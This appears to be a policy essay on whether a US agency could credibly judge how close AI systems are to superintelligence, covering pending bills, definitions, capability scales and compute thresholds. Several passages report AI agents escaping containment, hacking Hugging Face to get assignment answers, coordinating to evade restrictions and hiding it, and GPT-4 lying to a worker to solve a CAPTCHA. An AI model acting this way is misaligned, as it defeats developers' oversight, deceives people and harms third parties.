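# Can a Government Agency Credibly Assess How Close an AI System Is to Superintelligence?

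## What it would mean to say how close a system is

Some legislators in the United States want a government agency to assess how close AI systems are to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and help Congress determine "the potential for controlled AI systems to reach artificial superintelligence". The department would report within 360 days and at least once a year after that.

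The answer could affect what the government does, because the same bill would have the department draft options for government action, including nationalization, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". A year later the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill to outlaw the technology and create an agency to enforce the ban. To do so, the agency's officials would have to recognize superintelligence or its approach. Representative Jill Tokuda had already called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now" at a House hearing in June 2025, according to Transformer's newsletter report *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

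### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

The systems in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. To build one, a company starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. It runs the network over an enormous collection of text. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The company then trains the model in further rounds, rewarding it for following instructions and for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers don't program the resulting abilities directly, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and the results sometimes surprise them.

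The company may then sell access through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Before it does either, its own staff often use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training material for the next model. This use, called internal deployment, complicates any outside assessment because the most capable system in the world at a given moment may be one that the public cannot use. Problems can also go unnoticed. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That account comes from sponsors of a ban, who are trying to win support for it. The U.S. Senate bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone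 outside the developer's custody, so its prohibition on deployment would not cover in-house use. The duty to take part in testing, however, would apply to developers from the start of a training run.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserves superintelligence for systems with superhuman abilities in virtually every domain. The gap between the two is wide, since the median human cannot design a processor or prove a research theorem. But current models already outdo people in many respects, and the paper concludes that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Reaching AGI would therefore not mean that a system was halfway to superintelligence.

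People, including lawmakers, often blur the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence." I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name "superintelligence." *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for using all these labels interchangeably. In a hearing transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi describes AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities." Hawley and Blumenthal use almost the same words to define superintelligence.

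The strongest models of late 2026 fit neither label well. Working as agents, alone or in large teams, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. Yet a model that can solve an open research problem may misread a simple picture, or answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. In open-ended research, models rely on existing ideas, stop too readily at a first attempt and have trouble telling which findings matter, so people still direct and review much of the work. *From AGI to ASI* describes the models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

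### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House reasoned that today's systems far exceed what anyone envisioned when the older term came into use. A reader of American government documents could easily conclude from the new term that superintelligence has already arrived.

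The executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but kept an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including an email spam filter. Statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording. Dickey (2026) points out in *AI by any other name?* that this leaves organizations with two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, until November 28 according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

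The administration rebranded AI with a phrase that already had a technical meaning, which *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls "an existing term of art". Some experts consider the new usage more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Not everyone has adopted it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that refers to a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then goes back to "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would say "SI" only of a model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". That is the older sense of the word, and the one that matters when assessing how close a system is. The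 federal Super Intelligence Task Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, is a task force on AI, and its title implies no finding about how capable any system has become.

### Three meanings of "close"

A legislator who hears that a system is close to superintelligence might think it can already do most of what a superintelligence could do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure closeness in this sense, but to AGI rather than superintelligence. The paper compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The domains follow a theory of mental abilities that psychologists developed from human test results, and the paper adapts the psychologists' own tests for machines. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These scores are now more than a year old. A score of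 100% means parity with a well-educated adult, so the scale can't measure how far a system at that level is from superintelligence.

The legislator may care more about time, since bills and budgets follow schedules. Converting the gap into a date requires an assumption about speed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months, or about one point a month. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029. This estimate assumes that the pace stays constant, but progress might speed up as AI systems do more of the research, or it might stall on whichever domain turns out to be hardest.

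"Close" can also refer to what is still missing. A company can buy some of what a system lacks, such as chips, electricity and data, and if nothing else is missing, the rest is a matter of budgets and construction schedules. Other gaps may need a discovery. *A Definition of AGI* reports that the models it tested had a critical deficit in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they learn. A test can reveal such a deficit without showing whether more engineering will fix it or a new idea is needed. Predictions about this call for caution, because several abilities that researchers expected to require new ideas came instead from larger models and more training.

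Suppose a model earns full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory. If the domains count equally, it scores 90% and looks very close. But if nobody knows how to give it a lasting memory, closing the gap depends on a discovery that might come next month or in twenty years. Suppose another model scores 60% in every domain, and its developer has good evidence that more training will raise all ten scores and has already ordered the chips. Its ability gap is four times as large, yet it may well reach full marks first. An agency that reported only the scores would mislead a committee trying to work out how long it has to legislate.

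Even the 90% depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory counts double, the first model's score drops to 9/11, or 82%; if memory makes up half the total, it drops to 50%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes an earlier framework from Google DeepMind that treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. On that view, any single figure for distance depends on a judgment about which abilities matter most, and an agency that published the figure without the weights would be hiding the part most open to argument.

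### Measuring a present model and forecasting a future one

Measuring a model means giving it tasks under stated conditions and recording what it does. The result can be wrong if the tasks are a poor sample of the ability in question, the testers don't bring out the model's best work, or the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. But the model exists, so another team with the same access can run the test again. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* argues that a shortage of such empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to govern the technology well.

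A forecast concerns a model that nobody has built. One common way to forecast is to measure several generations of models on the same scale, fit a trend, assume that the trend will continue, and mark the point on the scale that would count as superintelligence. An error at any of these steps changes the predicted date, and the last two steps are not measurements. A forecast is also harder to check than a test result, because the only decisive check is to wait.

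The Hawley–Blumenthal bill conflates measuring what AI systems can do now with forecasting what they could become. Its sponsors want to use "comprehensive empirical evaluations" of existing systems to learn the potential of AI systems to reach superintelligence. Good tests could show that a model lacks some ability today, or that it has gained one since last year. To judge potential, the department's analysts would also need a theory of how AI progresses, and Congress would need to see that theory set out separately from the test results.

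Forecasters also differ about what they are forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the targets in use. A common target in expert surveys is a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Others are defined by economic value, by the capacity to act and generalize, or by a single decisive skill. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about current AI and still give very different dates because they are predicting different events.

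### What would make an assessment credible

A credible assessment measures the right thing, is calibrated, can be checked by others, and comes from people without a stake in the answer. An assessment can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do many other things a lawyer needs to do, such as keep track of a case for a year or notice that a client is leaving something out. Examiners rely on that link without testing it. The link may not hold for a model, so an agency that assumed it did could mistake exam skill for legal ability.

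Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated agency gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should occur. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can score an agency's calibration on that forecast alone. The agency would have to build a record on smaller questions, such as whether any model will complete a specified task by June, and then argue that its skill carries over to the larger one. A good record on short-range questions is some evidence that it does, but far from proof. Even a well-calibrated agency may not give Congress much useful information, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event the average rate for its kind, without distinguishing the likely ones from the unlikely ones.

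Others can check an assessment only if they, or at least some trusted outsiders, have the tasks, conditions, data and reasoning. The U.S. Senate bill provides for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations, but as part of a program of classified testing. There are good reasons for secrecy. Some results could help someone build a weapon, and published test questions end up in the next model's training data, which spoils them as a test. But with the testing classified, only people with security clearances could tell Congress that the department had made a mistake.

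A stake in the answer can bias an assessment in either direction. A company benefits from seeming close to superintelligence when it is raising money and far from it when it faces a regulator. An agency's budget may grow with the threat it reports, while a department charged with promoting AI may prefer calmer findings. Experts who have publicly committed to a date have staked their reputations on it. An agency could bar its staff from owning shares in AI companies, but it would find it harder to avoid relying on people from the industry, since many of those who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

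## Whether superintelligence can be defined and measured

An agency that reports to Congress must use the definition of "superintelligence" in its statute, if there is one. Congress has passed one law that orders officials to study progress toward AGI, but the law does not define AGI. Members have also proposed two bills that deal with superintelligence by name, but they define it so loosely that two careful assessors could agree on every test result for the same model and still disagree about whether the model is superintelligent.

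### What officials would have to do

The law is section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must analyze where frontier models and supporting technologies such as new chip designs are heading, and which of them could lead to AGI. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

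Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public document, as of June 30, 2026, showing that the committee had met or even existed. This proves little, because the Pentagon has no duty to announce the committee's creation or its meetings. They worry more about the committee's capacity, because it has no staff or budget of its own, its members already have some of the busiest jobs in the Pentagon, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due.

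Section 1535 mentions AGI four times but never defines it. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 2604, proposed a similar committee and defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive work. Because the law has no definition, the committee can choose its own, and that choice could determine whether its report describes AGI as present, near or remote.

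The Hawley–Blumenthal Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test AI systems and evaluate their potential to "approach artificial superintelligence", but it does not define what would count as approaching it. The department would have 90 days to start the testing program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers of models above a set amount of training compute would have to take part or pay at least $1 million a day. According to a summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, a broader technology bill devotes one title to an Energy Department program of the same name, so Congress could create such a program through either bill.

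The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that developers would not have to disclose a system before training it or using it internally. The department could ask a company about a system at those stages, but only if it already knew the system existed.

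The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems and "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

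A vague definition does less harm in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill than in the ban. If the Department of Energy can't tell whether a model meets the definition, it can explain the difficulty to Congress in its yearly update, whereas a prosecutor enforcing the ban would need a definite answer.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, clause by clause

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit," three characteristics, and a system needs all three. A strong model of late 2026 can do a day's skilled programming on its own but misreads some simple pictures.

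The bill's first characteristic is the ability to operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. The bill gives no number of hours and no success rate, so two assessors could fairly disagree about whether a model has this ability. One might say that it clearly does, because a day of skilled work is a long stretch and recent agents can find their way around the open internet. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and then hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The other assessor might reply that finding the answers to an assignment is a narrow objective, and that a broad one would be more like running a clinic for a year.

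The second characteristic is the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The bill doesn't specify which humans. A model that drafts contracts better than 60% of adults but worse than nearly every practicing lawyer would pass if compared with a typical adult, but not if compared with a practicing lawyer. Most adults can't do most professional tasks at all, so the choice of comparison group alone could change the result for a large share of the tasks on any list.

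The phrase "most domains or tasks" lets the department count either domains or tasks, and the two counts can give different results. Suppose the department draws up 100 tasks: 60 in writing and coding, 20 in spoken conversation and 20 in interpreting images. If the model matches people on 55 of the writing and coding tasks, 5 of the conversation tasks and 5 of the image tasks, it matches them on 65 of the 100 tasks but does well in only one of the three domains. The choice to make 60 of the 100 tasks writing and coding also strongly affects the result.

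The bill specifically includes domains and tasks related to learning. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. An assessor could reasonably say that a system that forgets each session does not learn as people do. A colleague could answer that an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them in the next session gets much of the same benefit.

The third characteristic is that the AI may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" and so escape people's control. It is hard to see what test result could show that a system lacks even the potential to do this. Current agents qualify on a generous reading, because they can rewrite their own instructions and tools, but not on a strict one, because their weights normally stay fixed while they work and people decide when to train the next model. The Hugging Face attack might not count here, even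 though the agents certainly got around human control, because they did it by hacking and concealment. Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination, but its account doesn't describe any agent modifying itself.

Under the bill, a system that lacks a characteristic still counts if someone could "easily" modify the system to include it. Without this provision, a developer could leave out one component and declare the system exempt. But the bill doesn't say who makes the modification or how much effort still counts as easy. Connecting a model to a file of notes takes an afternoon, but another round of training may be routine for the company that built the model and impossible for anyone else.

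The phrase also makes a model's legal status depend on other people's discoveries. Suppose a researcher publishes the first method for giving a certain model a lasting memory, and the method takes an hour to apply. The model may then legally become a superintelligence, even though its weights have not changed. A finding that a model is not superintelligent would therefore need a date and a list of the modifications the testers tried.

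An assessor who read all three characteristics generously would report that superintelligence, as the bill defines it, already exists, while one who read any of them strictly would report that it doesn't. More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the bill's words mean.

### Definitions that already cover human-level AI

"Match or exceed" sets a much lower bar than the usual sense of superintelligence. A system that equaled people across most tasks, and exceeded them at none, would have the second characteristic in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. If it also had autonomy and some capacity to change itself, it would be a superintelligence under the bill, though most researchers would call it an AGI. The sponsors may have intended this, since the bill's opening passage describes AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". That wording is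 still stricter than the definition, which requires only "most".

The definition in the Sanders–Casar proposal changed within three weeks. The summary released with the announcement on September 3 covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's models arguably meet that definition already, since a broad range can still leave out many tasks. The bill came out on September 23, and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. If so, a system that matches but does not exceed human performance would meet the first definition but not this part of the second.

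| Text | Comparison with humans | Breadth | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 (AGI) | None given | None given | None given |
| S. 2604 (AGI) | Potential to match or exceed | Most cognitive work | |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Match or exceed | Most domains or tasks | Must also be autonomous and potentially able to modify itself |
| Sanders–Casar summary, September 3 | Match or exceed | A broad range of domains or tasks | Alternatively, able to disempower humanity |
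| Sanders–Casar bill, September 23 | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | Alternatively, able to destroy or disempower humanity |

Some opponents of superintelligence define it far more strictly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to postpone the technology, describes it as AI smarter than humans "at all cognitive tasks". This definition avoids calling human-level AI superintelligent, but it would make a weak legal test. A system that beat everyone at 99 tasks out of 100 would not qualify, so a developer could stay within the law by keeping its system worse than humans at one unimportant task.

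The Sanders–Casar proposal's alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which, according to the summary, includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is a test of danger, and a system could meet it without being generally intelligent. For example, a program that was extremely good at breaking into power grids but useless at everything else might undermine a government. The new agency also could not test for this ability directly, because the only conclusive demonstration would be the disaster that the law is supposed to prevent.

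Perhaps for that reason, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a phrase quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Testers can look for these characteristics in an existing model, but some of them are not new. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4, during a test, told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, but it seems to be right about deception. Deception may be a good reason to regulate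 a model, but it is weak evidence of how close the model is to superintelligence, since GPT-4 could deceive people while still far short of AGI.

The vagueness could also defeat a prosecution. American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision that depended on whether a type of crime posed a serious potential risk of injury, because judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk and no way to know how much risk the provision required. An engineer accused of building a system with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity could make a similar argument.

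### Scales that researchers have built

Researchers have tried to define with numbers what the bills describe with words like "most" and "match". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by performance and separates narrow systems from general ones. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and one that is also general would be a superintelligence. The paper classified AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging and general.

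This scale specifies which humans to compare a system with, and it is the only research scale discussed here that has a level for superintelligence. But a general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so what counts as "most" is again unclear, and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for others to write.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does list specific criteria. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, the motive was that the term AGI has become a "constantly moving goalpost", because people revise the criteria whenever specialized systems master something that was thought to require human intellect. The paper sets out ten domains, worth ten points each, and divides each into narrower abilities. Mathematics, for instance, covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth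 two points each. The paper scored two models, with the following results.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
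| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual domains make any forecast from the totals look unreliable. GPT-5 was 43 points short of the maximum, and 23 of those points were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it scored the same as GPT-4. Anyone who extends a straight line through the totals is assuming that progress will spread to these three domains, even though their scores did not improve between the two models.

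Another drawback of borrowing from human psychology is that psychologists developed these tests to tell people apart, so they had little use for questions that every adult gets right. But AI systems may fail at things that nearly all adults can do, such as remembering on Thursday what they set out to do on Monday. A battery of human tests can miss such a weakness unless someone adds a test for it. Hendrycks and colleagues added tests of this kind for memory, and those tests exposed the largest deficit in the table.

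The 2025 AI capability indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, take a different approach. They use nine scales, covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels describing what a system can do, with the fifth equivalent to human ability. The OECD's experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are now badly out of date, which is a risk for any official scale that depends on a panel of experts to revise it.

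The OECD counts physical skills, but Morris and colleagues leave them out. A system that could do all the world's desk work but couldn't fold a shirt might therefore be rated Superhuman on Morris and colleagues' scale but only level 2 on part of the OECD's. Desk work probably matters more to a legislator worried about loss of control, while physical skills matter more to one worried about warehouse jobs.

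Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a successor to its earlier levels, in 2026. The paper lists ten cognitive abilities, including attention, metacognition and social cognition, and sets out a procedure for measuring them. Testers give the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then see where each system falls in the distribution of human results. This is an improvement for an agency because another team could repeat the procedure and check the answer. But a representative sample will contain very few of the world's best mathematicians or lawyers. The procedure can therefore show whether a system has passed the typical person, but it is much less useful for showing whether the system has passed everyone.

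### Turning a profile into one number

A committee will want a single figure, which it can get from a set of scores in several ways. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. The ordinary average is (9 × 100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 91. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is (100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) = 10^1.9, or about 79. The minimum is 10.

Each method involves an assumption about how far strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The ordinary average treats a point gained in one domain as making up for a point lost in another. The minimum allows no such compensation, so a system's overall score is its lowest domain score. The geometric mean falls in between because it responds to proportional changes. If the weak score doubles from 10 to 20, the ordinary average rises by one point, to 92, while the geometric mean rises by almost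 six, to about 85.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival system scores 84 in every domain, so its average, geometric mean and minimum are all 84. The first system, with its single score of 10, is ahead on the ordinary average (91 to 84) but behind on the geometric mean (79 to 84) and far behind on the minimum (10 to 84).

The stricter methods can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the minimum for each model is zero. The geometric mean is also zero, because it multiplies the scores together. An agency using either method would have told Congress that nothing had changed between 2023 and 2025, while the ordinary average more than doubled.

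The best method depends on the work. A bad memory hardly matters in a system that answers one question at a time, so the average describes such a system fairly well. But a bad memory could ruin a six-month research project, and the minimum may be the better guide there. Since no method suits every purpose, the agency should publish the ten scores alongside any total.

### Above the best humans

All these scales measure AI against human ability, and none extends beyond it. In 2025, GPT-5 earned all ten points in mathematics for work up to calculus. The models that have since proved long-open theorems would get the same score. The OECD's fifth level has the same limit.

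*Levels of AGI* has a top level for systems that outperform everyone, but it has no upper end. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would be in the same category as one a thousand times more capable. The percentiles that define the lower levels can also mislead, because they measure rank rather than skill. Suppose that skill in a profession follows a bell curve and that the profession has a million members. The step from Competent (50th percentile) to Expert (90th) is then 1.28 standard deviations, the step from Expert to Virtuoso (99th) is 1.05, and the step from Virtuoso to Superhuman, measured to the best of the million, is about 2.4. A system that improved at a steady rate would seem to stall just before the top, so an agency that counted levels would misjudge the time remaining.

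Removing the ceiling creates a new difficulty, because one very high score can hide many low ones. If 100 is human level, a system that scored 1,000 in mathematics and 50 in each of nine other domains would average 145. That average would make it look far beyond human level, even though it scored half the human level in nine of the ten domains. Its geometric mean would be about 67, which is more sensible, but someone would still have to decide what 1,000 in mathematics means.

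Chess has a scale that works above human level. The Elo system rates players by the results of their games, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them anywhere on the scale. After programs had beaten every human, their ratings could keep rising because they could still play one another and the rules of chess decided who won. A computer can likewise check a formal proof or run software, so examiners in those fields can set problems that no human has solved.

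Much other cognitive work cannot be checked this way. If a system proposes a strategy for ending a war and the people grading it cannot follow its reasoning, they may be unable to tell a brilliant idea from a plausible mistake. They could wait for the outcome, but that takes years and gives only one result. Measurement above human level is therefore likely to be good in mathematics and programming and poor in fields such as diplomacy, but superintelligence means exceeding people in nearly every field.

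### Whether any threshold makes sense

Some researchers doubt that it is worth looking for a threshold. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the effects of AI do not suddenly change at any level of capability. Economic effects depend on companies building products, reorganizing work and learning what the systems are good for, which took decades with earlier technologies such as electricity. The risks depend partly on how much power people give to a system, which no test of the system can measure.

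Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that an announcement that AGI had arrived wouldn't help anyone, including a government, decide what to do. If AGI is defined by a certain effect on the economy, people will recognize it only in hindsight. If it is defined by a set of abilities shown in a laboratory, people still won't know what its effects will be or when they will come.

The argument about adoption is persuasive for the economy as a whole but weaker for harms that don't require adoption. A company that used a very capable system internally to speed up its own research might change the pace of AI development without selling anything, and a small group that used one to make a weapon wouldn't need the rest of society to reorganize. A warning based on capability could still be useful in these cases.

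A second reply is that legislators need to set thresholds even where no natural one exists. In most American states, it is an offense to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher. Legislators chose a level that police can measure, within a range where the risk rises gradually. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could defend its threshold in the same way, as a convenient place to stop development.

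But this defense works only if someone can measure superintelligence, and there is no test for whether a system "exceeds human performance in most domains." A narrower rule might be testable. Congress could, for example, set the threshold at a system that completes at least eight of ten specified month-long research projects without human help. That number would be arbitrary, developers might train their systems to stop just short of it, and Congress would have to revise it often, but an agency could determine whether a given system had crossed it.

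An agency that only reports to Congress doesn't need a single threshold. The Pentagon's committee has the most freedom, because section 1535 leaves AGI undefined. In its January report, it could assess the same systems against several published definitions, so that Congress could see which conclusions depended on the definition.

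## Training compute as a measure of capability

Legislators may struggle to define superintelligence, but they can set an exact threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and several have. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (FLOP), and a number of American texts set one of 10^26. Both thresholds identify models for officials to examine, not superintelligence itself, and both rest on the assumption that a model trained with more computation can probably do more.

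Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Commerce Department dropped in May 2025, used the same figure. The Senate bill S. 2938 and some state reporting laws still use it.

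### Why regulators count operations

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, because training usually occupies many chips for two to four months and has to be planned. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission, estimates that a developer can tell whether it will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. Benchmarks and safety tests can't give that much warning because they need at least a partly trained model.

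Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 specialized chips, and buying and running that many chips creates purchase orders, electricity bills and often a cloud provider's records. An inspector can check a developer's declared compute against these records without seeing its code or data. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, because few can afford to reach it.

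Training compute is used as a measure of capability mainly because the two have risen together. Over about a decade, the compute used to train leading models grew by around eight orders of magnitude, while language models went from writing barely coherent sentences to writing working programs.

### Counting the operations in one model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it performs about two operations for each of its parameters, or weights: a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward costs about twice as much, or four operations each. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

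C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. The rule ignores some extra computation that long passages require. Erben and colleagues include it and get 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the active ones.

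A second method is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, usually 20% to 60%. Each of Meta's chips could perform close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16,384 of them would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If an inspector found that the chips had run for a year, the declaration would be incomplete.

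Training compute is easy to calculate, but someone has to decide which operations count. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. They may leave out failed experiments, and their estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%.

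Many developers publish neither their models' parameter counts nor the number of training tokens. In those cases, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough for a rough list of large models. But if an agency used these estimates to judge a model's capability, its reasoning would be circular, because the estimates are themselves based on benchmark scores.

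### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its error at predicting text. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors and extend it to larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The error L, called the loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrinks the third. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

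For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A model with ten times as many of each, and so a hundred times the compute, gets 1.81. This means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Developers can predict such an improvement well before they train the larger model, but the percentages don't show whether that model can manage a research project or break into a power grid.

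A small, steady gain in accuracy on each step can cause a sudden jump in how often a model finishes a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of its attempts, but at 95% it finishes about 60%. To forecast the jump, an agency would need to know how the loss affects accuracy on each step, and the scaling law doesn't give that.

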